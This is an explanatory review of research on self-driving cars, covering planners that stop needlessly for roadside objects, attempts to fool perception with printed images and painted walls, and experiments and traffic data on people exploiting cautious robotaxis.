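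In 2022, Wan and colleagues found that self-driving software stopped unnecessarily for boxes and bicycles beside the road. Checking whether a detected object was only a picture would not have helped, because the objects were real and the software had detected them correctly.

To find such failures automatically, the team defined unnecessary stops using rules based on normal driving. For example, a car should not give up driving along a lane because of objects outside it. The team's testing tool, PlanFuzz, takes a simulated scene and adds objects that should not make the car give up under these rules. It measures how close the planning software comes to giving up, then alters the scenes that came closest and tries again. If the car gives up when the rules say it should not, PlanFuzz has found a flaw. It took 46 seconds on average to find each one, while a general-purpose testing tool found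 none in 24 hours.

Wan and colleagues tested three planning programs from two open-source systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. They found nine flaws, with at least one in each program. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. The team attributed one flaw to a likely programming bug and the other eight to excessive caution.

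They examined three of the flaws in detail:

- Autoware keeps a safety margin around objects. With cardboard boxes on both sides of a clear road, it calculated that there was no room to pass. The simulated car was still waiting after 30 minutes, and the code confirmed that it would never move.
- At a four-way stop, Apollo waits for vehicles that arrived first. It mistook parked bicycles beside the road for waiting traffic and stayed at an empty junction.
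- Apollo gave up a lane change because a car was following it, although the lane it wanted to enter was empty.

Because the simulations ran each complete driving system, including its perception and control software, they are good evidence that these versions of Apollo and Autoware would make the wrong decision in these scenes. At least one flaw was in both Apollo 5.0 and 6.0, the latest version at the time, so a new release does not necessarily remove a weakness that nobody has reported.

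The team also drove a Lincoln past a box and a rubbish bin in a car park and recorded the scene with lidar. When they ran Autoware on the recording, it detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. This rules out unrealistic simulated sensor data as the cause of the failure. But a person was driving, so the test does not show what the car would have done under Autoware's control.

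These results do not prove that a commercial robotaxi would stop in the same places. Wan and colleagues had no access to the software of companies such as Waymo, which may use different safety margins or a learned planner. Even Baidu's robotaxis may not run the public version of Apollo. A commercial car may also have remote staff who can help it move, though they sometimes fail. A PlanFuzz test that finds no flaw also does not prove that a system is safe, because the tool may have missed one.

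The eight flaws caused by caution are hard to fix. A smaller safety margin would let the car pass the boxes, but also let it pass closer to a person. Wan and colleagues suggest making the margin depend on speed, since a slow car needs less room, but they left the design for later work. In Route Fifty's *Roadside Objects Can Trick Driverless Cars*, Qi Alfred Chen said he understood why companies favor caution after fatal crashes cost Uber and Tesla money and damaged their reputations, but that too much caution can also make roads less safe.

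### T-shirts and bus advertisements

Most public demonstrations are less controlled than these studies. Jason Carr, who lives in Arizona, stood near the edge of a road in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign, and a Waymo stopped. It drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt, CarExpert reports. Some viewers thought the car had simply stopped for a pedestrian. Carr repeated the test from the footpath, and Waymos stopped in three of four attempts.

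Hiding the shirt was a useful comparison, because Carr was still there when the car moved off. But he chose the places and filmed the tests himself, and there were only four attempts. If they were a fair sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A better test would have included many passes with a plain shirt, in random order, with somebody else recording the results.

It is also unclear whether stopping was a mistake. Road workers and school crossing guards hold up stop signs, and cars have to obey them. RT en Español's *Descubren el 'mayor miedo' de un coche autónomo* (November 2026) described a viral video in which a person in a high-visibility vest walked towards a Waymo with a stop sign, and the car backed over a crosswalk and turned away. RT is a Russian state outlet, and its description does not establish whether the person was a road worker or a prankster. If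 it was a road worker, the car may have been right to retreat.

The evidence about printed people is weaker still. John McDermid, a software expert at the University of York who advises the UK government on autonomous vehicles, said that a driverless car had made an emergency stop for life-size pictures of actors on a bus advertisement for the 2015 film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* The headline of Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* attributes the stop to Waymo, but the article says that McDermid did not name the company or say when it happened. The film's age suggests that the car may have been an early prototype. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which summarises a report in The Telegraph, says that no injuries were reported.

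In a similar story from Australia, a Tesla on Autopilot kept stopping because it mistook a picture of the radio presenter Ben Fordham on a bus for a pedestrian, according to EFTM (2020), whose only source was a tweet. The mistake is plausible, since a standard object detector has marked people in advertisements as pedestrians. But two anecdotes cannot show how often cars brake for advertisements, or whether current cars still do.

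The advertisers put the pictures on the buses to sell a film and a radio programme, not to stop cars. These cases show that a weakness may have existed, but not that anyone exploited it.

### The painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober tested the opposite error, in which a car fails to stop for a real obstacle. He drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot at 40 mph towards a Styrofoam wall painted to look like the road ahead, and the car went straight through it, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*. His video of the test had more than 20 million views within days.

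The video was called "Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?", but Autopilot is a driver assistance system. According to PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025), Rober used an older version of Autopilot. He compared the Tesla with a car that had lidar. The video heavily promoted Luminar, which made the lidar, and some critics claimed that Autopilot was not on, as TechYes' *Mark rober tesla youtube autopilot lidar fake claims* recounts. Tangermann's *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* also covers the dispute.

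If Autopilot was on, the crash shows that one car on one software version could fail to stop for a solid wall. It does not show how often this would happen or how Tesla's newer software would perform. Measuring the painting's effect would require repeated runs at a plain wall in the same conditions.

Even so, the video is a useful comparison with the phantom study, in which a Tesla braked for a nonexistent person in 2020. The Tesla in the 2025 video failed to brake for a real wall. Making that car more cautious about anything resembling an obstacle might not have helped, because the wall looked like an open road and the car needed information that was not in the picture.

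### Other sensors, depth and maps

Lidar can supply that information by measuring the distance to the wall, whatever is painted on it. Charlie Miller, who worked on security at the robotaxi company Cruise, told WIRED that the phantom attacks would not have worked on lidar and would have failed against most truly autonomous cars. His argument makes sense for flat images. But Nassi and colleagues did not test a car with lidar, and Miller was defending the kind of car his employer built.

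A second sensor helps only if the software has a rule for when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a lidar make independent errors, and each misses 1% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of empty scenes.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Brake only if both do | 1.99% | 0.01% |

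If a picture always fools the camera, a car using the "either" rule always brakes. A car using the "both" rule brakes only 1% of the time, but it misses nearly 200 times as many real obstacles. Ben Nassi told WIRED that "mitigating phantoms comes with a price," because a system that ignores whatever its other sensors cannot confirm will probably have some accidents. Miller replied that cars with lidar had already solved this problem. Real systems can do better than both rules by accounting for how reliable each sensor is in the current conditions, for example by relying less on the camera in the dark.

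More sensors also cost money, and PetaPixel notes that cameras are cheaper. The difference matters more for a private car than for a robotaxi that earns fares all day. A car can estimate depth without extra hardware by tracking how its camera's view changes as it moves. That might have exposed the painted wall, because a flat picture and a real road change differently as a car approaches. The depth check in GhostBusters uses this principle but was tested on signs. Real road signs are flat too, so depth alone cannot show whether a sign is genuine.

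Lidar would not have helped in the T-shirt case either, since Carr was a solid person standing by a real road. A detailed map could show that no stop sign belongs there, but a car that ignored every sign missing from its map would also ignore a crossing guard's stop sign, and a map cannot include pedestrians. Such maps are also expensive to maintain.

None of these measures would fix the flaws in Apollo and Autoware, because those systems had already located the boxes and bicycles correctly. Better perception also would not stop people from using real objects, as protesters have done with traffic cones.

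## Experiments on whether people exploit a car that always yields

A person can stop a self-driving car just by stepping into the road. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, predicted that pedestrians would do this routinely in cities full of self-driving cars. No such city existed, so he used game theory. Researchers have since tested parts of the prediction with online games, virtual reality and real vehicles.

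### The crosswalk game

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. In Millard-Ball's version, a car and a pedestrian both want to go first at a crosswalk. US law gives the pedestrian priority, but pedestrians in most places let cars go first, because they would be hurt far worse in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

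*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) assigns hypothetical values to the outcomes of the game. Losing time counts as −1, gaining time counts as +1, and a crash is much worse for both sides.

| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian −1, car −1 | Pedestrian −1, car 1 |
| Pedestrian walks | Pedestrian 1, car −1 | Pedestrian −1,000, car −100 |

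The pedestrian can reason as follows:

1. Waiting gets −1 whatever the car does.
2. Walking gets 1 if the car yields and −1,000 if it does not. If the car yields with probability p, the average is p − 1,000(1 − p).
3. Walking is better when this average is above −1, which means when p is above 999/1,001, or about 99.8%.
4. If the car is certain to yield, p is 1. Walking then gets 1 and waiting gets −1, so walking is the best response.

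With human drivers, waiting is the better choice even if only one in 400 would fail to stop. If the pedestrian lost 1,000,000 in a crash instead of 1,000, walking would make sense only if fewer than about one car in 500,000 failed to stop. So to walk, people have to be almost certain that the car will yield, not just think that it drives carefully.

In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian gave way to a car with a human driver but crossed in front of a self-driving car, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. He concluded that pedestrians will be able to cross with impunity, which may encourage neighbourhoods designed for walking. He also concluded that the cars will be slow in busy streets, so fewer people may want them. He compared the passenger's experience to a drive along a road full of unsupervised five-year-olds.

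City planners could respond by fencing off the pavement, removing crosswalks and penalising jaywalkers to protect traffic speeds, or by giving pedestrians more of the street and keeping cars at the edge of busy districts.

The prediction holds only if the car has enough distance to brake, since even a car that always yields can't stop in time for someone who steps out too late. It also depends on people knowing which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that while self-driving and human-driven cars share the road, people who can't tell them apart may keep waiting.

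If both sides are too cautious, they can also both end up waiting, as in the top left cell of the table. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses a similar meeting between a car and a family. If the car guards against anything the family might do, neither makes progress.

### A car that answered bullying with delay

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Cooper, Lee and colleagues at Brown University tested whether drivers would take advantage of a cautious car and whether the car could discourage them. People recruited online steered a car on their screen towards a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other side. The car that started closer had the right of way. Each person played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them. They earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they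 took to get across.

A control group of 18 people faced a car that obeyed the right-of-way rules but backed off the bridge whenever there was a risk of collision. Cooper and colleagues counted a person as bullying the car if they forced it back and finished first when the car had the right of way, or if they blocked it until the 26-second round ended.

The other 37 people faced a car that was just as cautious at first. After that, it cooperated if the person had obeyed the rules in the previous round and punished them if they had bullied it.

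The researchers chose the punishment by setting a cap, θ, on what the person could earn in the punished round. Of all the policies π that kept to the cap, the car used the one that earned it the most:

maximise V_car(π), subject to V_person(π) ≤ θ.

Both values assume the person makes the best response to π. With θ set at 2 cents, the car took the bridge first and held the person up for 18 seconds before it finished crossing. Without a cap, the car would have earned the most by always going first, at the person's expense. The harshest possible punishment was to block the person forever, but then the car would never have got across either.

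In the simplified game used for these calculations, a person earned about 12 cents if the car let them go first and 10 cents if they waited for it to cross at normal speed. A person who bullied the car therefore gained about 2 cents, then lost at least 8 cents to the punishment in the next round.

Two people in the control group and six in the punished group never bullied the car, about 15% of all participants. The other 16 people in the control group all bullied it more than once. In the punished group, 14 of the 31 who bullied the car stopped after the first time. The groups were small, but this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016). The other 17 people in the punished group tried again, but most of them gave up after a few rounds.

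The car also honked while a person was bullying it and throughout each punished round. Cooper and colleagues noticed that without the horn, people did not understand why the car was so slow. The researchers could not separate the effects of the horn and the delay, although participants' comments suggested that the delay mattered more. One wrote that the gain from bullying was "quickly lost in the next round".

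In the control group, only 32% called their own driving fair, while 91% said the car had driven fairly. Most of them seem to have known they were behaving badly and continued because it benefited them. In the punished group, 73% called their own driving fair and 85% still said the car's was, so the punishment caused little resentment.

### Jaywalking in virtual reality

Şahin and colleagues, who devised the payoffs above, also ran an experiment in which participants, unlike the drivers in the bridge game, had to think about being run over. They asked 36 people in virtual-reality headsets to deliver pizzas across a busy virtual street by physically walking the 12 metres. When a gap of about three seconds opened in the traffic, participants could cross in front of the next vehicle or wait until the road was clear.

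That vehicle was either automated or driven by a person. Automated vehicles always stopped, and participants knew this because the researchers had told them. Human drivers stopped only if the participant signalled, and then only half the time. Each delivery earned one point, plus another if it was on time. In the urgent trials, participants could get the second point only by crossing in the gap.

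The estimated chance of crossing was 73% in front of an automated vehicle and 26% in front of a human driver. When Şahin and colleagues looked only at cases where the human driver would also have stopped, the difference disappeared, with 71% crossing in front of automated vehicles and 72% in front of human drivers. They concluded that people respond to the risk of a crash and not to automation itself.

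This second comparison is less reliable because the researchers chose which trials to include partly by what participants had done in them. For example, they left out people who had rushed in front of a human driver without signalling. Selecting trials this way can hide a real difference or create a false one. Including automated vehicles that did not stop would also have been a more direct test, but the study had none.

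Some participants became very confident. One said he crossed in front of automated vehicles without waiting for the blue light that showed they were slowing down. On a real road this could be fatal, since even a perfect driving system can't stop a car instantly.

### Police, bystanders and a mother with her child

The game in the table has only two players, but real streets also have bystanders. Sociologists use "social control" to mean the rewards and penalties, from fines to disapproving looks, that get people to follow a society's rules. Şahin and colleagues tested its effect by varying who else was at the roadside.

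| Who else was there | Chance of crossing | Chance of crossing when any driver would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 38% | 81% |
| A police officer | 16% | 36% |
| A mother and child, waiting | 39% | 73% |
| A person who walked out first | 74% | 100% |

In front of automated vehicles, where people had the most to gain, an officer's presence lowered the chance of crossing by 36 percentage points.

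However, this officer was much more effective than real police would be. The officer caught half of those who crossed in front of traffic, and they lost all their points for that delivery. Crossing therefore earned one point on average. Waiting earned one point in urgent trials and two in the others, so with an officer present, crossing never earned more on average than waiting. Participants did not know the exact odds, but they had experienced being caught during practice. The result could reflect a calculation of points rather than respect for the law.

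The effect of the person who walked out first is also hard to interpret. This character stopped the traffic, so participants could follow without forcing any vehicle to brake. Şahin and colleagues accept that participants may have been taking advantage of the stopped traffic more than copying a bad example.

The mother and child made no clear difference to how participants behaved, although most said when asked that they would obey the rules in front of children in real traffic. Either the cartoon child was not convincing enough, or participants overestimated how well they behave.

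Exploiting automated cars could also damage the rules that people follow with each other. Şahin and colleagues argue that if drivers often ignore an automated car's priority at a junction, they may stop trusting the priority rule in general and have to negotiate every time. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado (2023) describes how drivers take turns at junctions by unspoken agreement, and warns that automation could weaken such habits as well as strengthen them.

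### Whether people treat a machine worse than a person

People may take advantage of a self-driving car partly because they feel less guilty about it, and not only because the risk is low. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with either another person or an AI system. Players expected the AI to cooperate as much as a person would, but they cooperated less with the AI than with a person.

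This seems to conflict with the second virtual-street analysis, where people treated both kinds of vehicle alike once the risk was equal. But nobody can get hurt in an economic game, so only concern for the other side restrains a player. A pedestrian also fears being hit, and that fear may matter so much that a small difference in guilt has no visible effect. If so, guilt would matter more in low-risk cases, such as when a driver decides whether to let a self-driving car join a queue of slow traffic.

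### Drivers and the gaps they accept

For a driver, exploiting a cautious car usually means pulling out into a smaller gap. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang (2022) planned a driving-simulator experiment, but because of the pandemic they instead showed 36 people recorded simulator scenes online and asked what they would do. A questionnaire had classified 12 of the participants as aggressive drivers, 12 as moderate and 12 as defensive.

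In four scenes, the video stopped just before showing what the other car would do. Participants then chose, for example, between waiting for an oncoming car and turning across its path. For aggressive drivers, the odds of the pushy choice were 2.6 times as high when the other car was automated (p = 0.04). Across all participants, the difference was not significant (p = 0.19).

Ma and Zhang tested directly whether the type of car affected the three groups differently and found no significant evidence that it did (p = 0.34), so the study does not show that only aggressive drivers exploit self-driving cars. With 12 people in each group, one group can easily pass the usual threshold for significance while the others just miss it.

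Ma and Zhang also asked what people would do behind an automated car. Aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to want to do something other than follow it, such as overtake or honk. These automated cars were programmed to make more defensive decisions than the human-driven ones, so people may have been impatient with a hesitant car rather than trying to take advantage of it.

Being in a hurry may matter more than personality. Ma and Zhang cite an earlier simulator experiment by Trende and colleagues, in which drivers under time pressure accepted smaller gaps in front of automated cars. Without time pressure, there was no clear difference.

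Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, studied the question on a real road in the Netherlands. Eighteen men driving their own cars repeatedly met the same Toyota Prius. In some runs it looked like an ordinary car, and in others it had a fake lidar on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker. The same professional driver drove it at the same speeds every time, so any change in participants' behaviour came from what they believed about the car.

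As the Prius approached at 40 km/h, participants lowered a hand to mark the last moment when they would still have pulled out in front of it. The critical gap, which is the time between the two cars at that moment, was significantly smaller when the Prius looked automated. But nobody pulled out, so lowering a hand a little late had no consequences.

Participants did drive for the rest of each run. They followed the Prius at the same distance whether or not it looked automated. Nine of them read that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do. After that, they cut back in closer when they overtook it, leaving an average gap of 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds in runs before anyone had read anything about the car.

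This pattern suggests that participants were relying on the car to react. They took more risk when moving in front of the Prius, which would have to brake if they had misjudged, than when they were behind it and had to keep a safe distance themselves.

The effect of the safety message is less certain. Among those who read it, the average critical gap in front of the "self-driving" Prius fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. Among those who instead read that the car sometimes missed things, the gap barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds. But the groups differed before reading the messages, and everyone read their message before their last three meetings with the "self-driving" car, so practice may explain part of the fall. Participants also said that the Prius's visible driver reassured them.

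Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In the simulator study *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants changed how they drove, but not in the same direction. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some drivers sped up to merge ahead of others, while some kept a larger distance because they found the automated cars reckless.

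### Pedestrians who met a real vehicle

An early field study, *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), had less worrying results. A driver wearing a costume that looked like an empty car seat drove around the Stanford campus in a car with fake sensors and the words "Stanford Autonomous Car" on it. Cameras recorded 67 pedestrians and cyclists who met the car, and 26 of the 30 people interviewed believed it was driving itself.

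Nearly everyone behaved normally. Only two people clearly avoided the car by walking around it, on a day when the driver deliberately made it lurch forward after stopping. People were also forgiving, and one said a human driver who did the same would have got "a really negative reaction".

This does not count against Millard-Ball's prediction, because the study gave people little to exploit. Pedestrians already had the right of way at the crosswalk. Most were probably seeing a driverless car for the first time, so they had not learned from experience that it would always yield. The study also did not compare the car with an ordinary one. Şahin and colleagues cite another study with a hidden driver, in which some people obstructed the car, sometimes by deliberately stepping in front of it.

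*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes a newer experiment with a small self-driving vehicle that did not always yield. (Rakshit Soni is not the Soni of the Dutch test.) The vehicle played a longer version of chicken. Every half second, if it and a pedestrian were about to meet, its software chose between full and half speed. The chance of slowing rose as they got closer but never reached 100%, so the pedestrian could not be sure of going first.

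Each of 27 people crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle won 43%. A vehicle that always yields would presumably win almost none, but Soni and Fox did not test one, so the experiment does not measure how much the uncertainty helped.

The vehicle was also limited to 0.2 metres per second for safety, and pedestrians had to take tiny steps to match. Soni and Fox calculated from the pedestrians' choices that they would have given up about three seconds to avoid a clash, whereas avoiding a real collision should be worth millions of seconds. The pedestrians were probably trying to avoid an awkward near miss rather than an injury.

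A passenger held a switch and would release it to stop the vehicle if anyone was in danger. The passenger did this three times, and all three pedestrians said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would not have been so bold without that safeguard. The software had made the vehicle less predictable, so they exploited the passenger, the one part of the system that would reliably stop the vehicle.

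### What participants could gain and lose

| Experiment | People | Time or encounters per person | Reward for pushing ahead | Physical danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge game | 55 | 20 short rounds | A few cents | None |
| Virtual street | 36 | About 30 minutes | A point, in urgent trials | None |
| Recorded driving scenes | 36 | 45 to 60 minutes | None | None |
| Dutch road | 18 | 10 runs | None | Low, and none when judging gaps |
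| Ghost Driver | 67 | Usually one encounter | A few seconds | Low |
| Slow vehicle | 27 | 20 crossings | Finishing sooner | Very low |

Paying people to be fast and removing the danger both make exploitation more likely. One participant in the bridge game wrote about doing whatever it took to "win". The same person might wait on a real bridge, where a mistake could wreck the car. The rates from the bridge and the virtual street are therefore weak evidence of how many people would behave this way in traffic.

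Other features of the experiments probably made exploitation less likely. Most participants knew that researchers were watching them. They also had an hour at most to learn what the car would do, while a commuter may meet the same fleet every day for years. Cooper and colleagues expect that bullying the cautious car would have stayed common in a longer game. Nobody in these studies came back weeks later, so the experiments can't show whether habits grow or fade as the novelty wears off.

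The participants were not typical either. The Dutch test used only men, most of them in technical jobs, and the average age of participants in the virtual street experiment was 25. Records of real traffic avoid these problems but give researchers much less control. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), for example, uses records of drivers cutting in front of Waymos.

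The bridge game is still good evidence for the narrower claim that people who take advantage of a cautious car will often stop when they lose something by it. Both groups faced the same car until they first took advantage of it, and they behaved very differently afterwards.

### Whether a real car could punish anyone

This kind of punishment is much harder on a street. In the bridge game, the same person came back every round, but a driver who cuts off a robotaxi may never meet that car again. To punish the driver later, the company would need to recognise them, perhaps by number plate, and pass the information to its other cars. Pedestrians have no number plates, and many people would object to a company storing images of their faces. Without a way to identify people, a car that punished whoever it met next would usually punish the wrong person.

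The 18-second delay would also hold up the car's own passengers and everyone in the queue behind. It is an open question whether a car may lawfully block a road on purpose or sound its horn the whole time, and the answer may differ between countries. Cooper and colleagues did not fit their method around the safety rules of a real self-driving car, leaving that to future work.

A company cannot threaten people with physical harm, and Cooper and colleagues deliberately ruled out such a threat. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, reports that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their self-driving cars, which gives them a strong reason to avoid contact with pedestrians.

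Soni and Fox hope that a car could rely on something milder, such as coming uncomfortably close. But in their experiment, the software ignored pedestrians when it planned the vehicle's path, and only the passenger's switch guaranteed that the vehicle would not hit them. A robotaxi has no such passenger. At normal speeds, a car that comes that close also has less room to stop if someone trips.

A car can be firmer without punishing anyone if it takes its turn when it has the right of way. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Jurgis Karpus asked whether a polite car that nobody lets in should become "less polite and more aggressive in order to be useful". Waymo has already made its cars more assertive. Being firmer could work against a driver edging forward, but the car still has to stop for anyone already in its path.

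Police and courts could punish people instead, as they do for other traffic offences. In Şahin and colleagues' payoffs, a pedestrian who walks out in front of a car that is certain to yield gains 2 units compared with waiting. If police caught one such crossing in 100, the fine would have to exceed 200 units to make waiting the better choice. That is 200 times the 1-unit loss from waiting itself.

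## Traffic records of robotaxis, and how their driving was changed

A Waymo's sensors record the movements of passing drivers, who, unlike people in an experiment, are unlikely to think that anyone is studying them. Waymo has published some of these recordings as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, by Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou of the University of South Florida, used them to measure how much room drivers left when they cut in front of a Waymo.

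### Cutting in front of a Waymo

The dataset has about 104,000 clips, each about nine seconds long. The team kept 25,906 clips from highways and main roads in which the Waymo drove at 18 km/h or more for at least five seconds in a row. Software then searched these clips for vehicles that cut in from the next lane, in front of the Waymo or another car within 75 metres of it. The gap is the distance from the rear of the vehicle cutting in to the front of the car behind, measured when the vehicle enters the lane.

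| | Ahead of the Waymo | Ahead of other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap when the car behind was doing 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.90 km/h | 3.83 km/h |

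The two-metre difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 5.76 × 10⁻⁸), but the gaps in the two groups overlap a lot. In a random pair of cut-ins, one from each group, the one ahead of the Waymo would have the smaller gap about 57% of the time.

Speed explains little of the difference. When Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cut-ins where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the gap ahead of the Waymo was still 1.74 metres smaller. But the very smallest gaps were rarer ahead of the Waymo, so if drivers were exploiting it, they were mostly not squeezing in as tightly as possible.

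### Whether the smaller gaps were more dangerous

The researchers consider any gap under 10 metres at least a moderate risk. By that standard, 68.0% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo were risky, compared with 51.8% of the others. But the danger also depends on speed. A car that cuts in 7 metres ahead and pulls away is less dangerous than one that cuts in 12 metres ahead and brakes.

In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo, the team could not calculate a time to collision because the two cars were not getting closer. The speed measurements show that the car cutting in was usually faster, so the gap was growing. One passage in the paper instead attributes the lack of a time to collision to the Waymo being at least as fast as the other car, which cannot be right because a faster Waymo would have been catching up.

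When a car cuts in front of a Waymo at the median gap of 7.58 metres and the median speed advantage of 6.90 km/h, the gap grows to 11.4 metres in two seconds if neither car changes speed. With the medians for cut-ins in front of other cars, the gap grows from 9.57 to 11.7 metres, so most of the difference disappears. The calculation is rough because a median gap and a median speed advantage may come from different cut-ins, but it weakens the claim that drivers put themselves in more danger when they cut in front of a Waymo.

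In the one case that Alhuraish and colleagues describe in detail, the driver braked after cutting in front of a Waymo. The gap shrank to 5 metres, and at one point the cars would have collided in 1.1 seconds if neither had changed speed. The researchers call this case representative, but the Waymo was already catching up when the other car entered its lane, which was true of fewer than one in ten cut-ins.

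For cut-ins ahead of the Waymo, the median of the smallest distance during the lane change was 12.10 metres, larger than the median gap of 7.58 metres at the start. This should be impossible, because the smallest distance during a lane change cannot be larger than the gap at its start. The mistake may affect only the smallest distances, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figures until another team has repeated the analysis.

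### Why drivers left less room

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest two reasons why drivers may leave a smaller gap when they cut in front of a Waymo. Some may deliberately take gaps they would refuse in front of a human driver, because they know the Waymo will give way. Others may feel safer in front of a car that brakes smoothly and reliably. Their confidence would be justified, since the Waymo typically slowed by 2.42 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, and other cars by only 1.42 km/h. Recordings of the drivers' movements cannot show which reason applied.

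The Waymo's driving could also explain part of the difference. The researchers acknowledge that it keeps a longer distance from the car in front than human drivers do, so a faster driver can move over soon after passing the Waymo and then pull away. Between two human drivers who are close together, the same driver has to fit into whatever room there is, which might be why gaps under 5 metres were more common there. To separate this effect from a change in attitude, the researchers would also need to count the gaps that drivers saw but didn't take.

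The software found 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of other cars as ahead of Waymos. But each clip has only one Waymo and may have many other cars, so the totals don't show whether drivers are more likely to cut in front of a Waymo than in front of another car.

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that driving software keep at least two metres of extra distance when a car is in the next lane. This would give the Waymo more time to react, but it might also make cutting in easier. They also ask whether self-driving cars should be slightly less predictable, so that drivers cannot count on them to give way.

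### Recordings from before 2021

The cut-in study appeared in 2026, but it uses a dataset that has contained the same driving since its release in 2021, as Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*. Later versions added details such as better maps, but no new trips. The cut-ins therefore show how drivers treated Waymos in 2020 or earlier, and cannot show whether exploitation has grown or declined since.

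Few drivers had much experience of driverless cars at that time. Waymo reported only 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, and it began driving without one in San Francisco in 2022. The cars in the San Francisco clips presumably had a person in the driver's seat. Drivers who cut in may have been counting on that person or not have known that the car was driving itself.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the dataset with film they took from a helicopter over Phoenix in January 2023. The dataset showed less close following and less hard braking than the film. One likely reason is that Waymo's software smooths each vehicle's path using images from before and after each moment, which removes sudden movements. Some of the mismatch could also arise because the film covers different roads and newer Waymo software. The smoothing affects cut-ins ahead of both kinds of car, so it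 does not by itself explain the two-metre difference, but it may hide some of the riskiest behaviour.

### Drivers who follow automated cars

Researchers have also measured how closely people follow automated cars, usually by time headway, the number of seconds between one car and the next. Alhuraish and colleagues cite Rahmati and colleagues (2019), who found shorter headways behind an automated test car than behind an ordinary one. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2022), who found shorter headways and less steady driving behind Waymos in the company's published recordings.

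*Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* also reports that human drivers keep shorter and less variable headways behind automated cars. It combines recordings from Lyft's self-driving cars with an older dataset of ordinary traffic. The analysis includes an adjustment for the data source, but differences in roads and recording methods could still explain part of the result.

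Many researchers conclude from such findings that people change their behaviour when the car ahead is automated. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, point out that other factors may be involved. For example, if an automated car speeds up and slows down gently, the driver behind can stay closer without taking more risk, and without caring whether it is automated.

The Dutch road test fits this explanation, because drivers followed the Prius at the same distance whether or not it looked automated. But *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites earlier work in which drivers responded differently to automated cars only when they could recognise them. This suggests that people's beliefs about a car can also matter. Waymos are easy to recognise, so both effects could be present in the company's recordings.

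### Waymo's cars become more assertive

In June 2025, SFist reported that Waymo's cars had begun to drive more like people. William Riggs, a professor who studied them from the passenger seat, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness". David Margines, a product director at Waymo, confirmed that engineers had been testing such behaviour to get passengers to their destinations sooner. He also said that assertive cars are more predictable to other drivers, and that they were safer according to company data, which SFist had not seen.

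By the end of the year, other people in San Francisco had noticed too. Bindley spoke to a driver who had watched two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. A pedestrian said a Waymo sped up as soon as he had passed in front of it. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. In nearby San Bruno, police stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. These accounts suggest a change, but nobody counted how often the cars had done such things before.

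Chris Ludwick, a Waymo manager, told Bindley that passive cars cause disruption, and said that the company could not have expanded in San Francisco without more assertive ones. He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the road. The law forbids crossing a double yellow line but also forbids obstructing traffic, and Waymos now cross the line to get past the truck.

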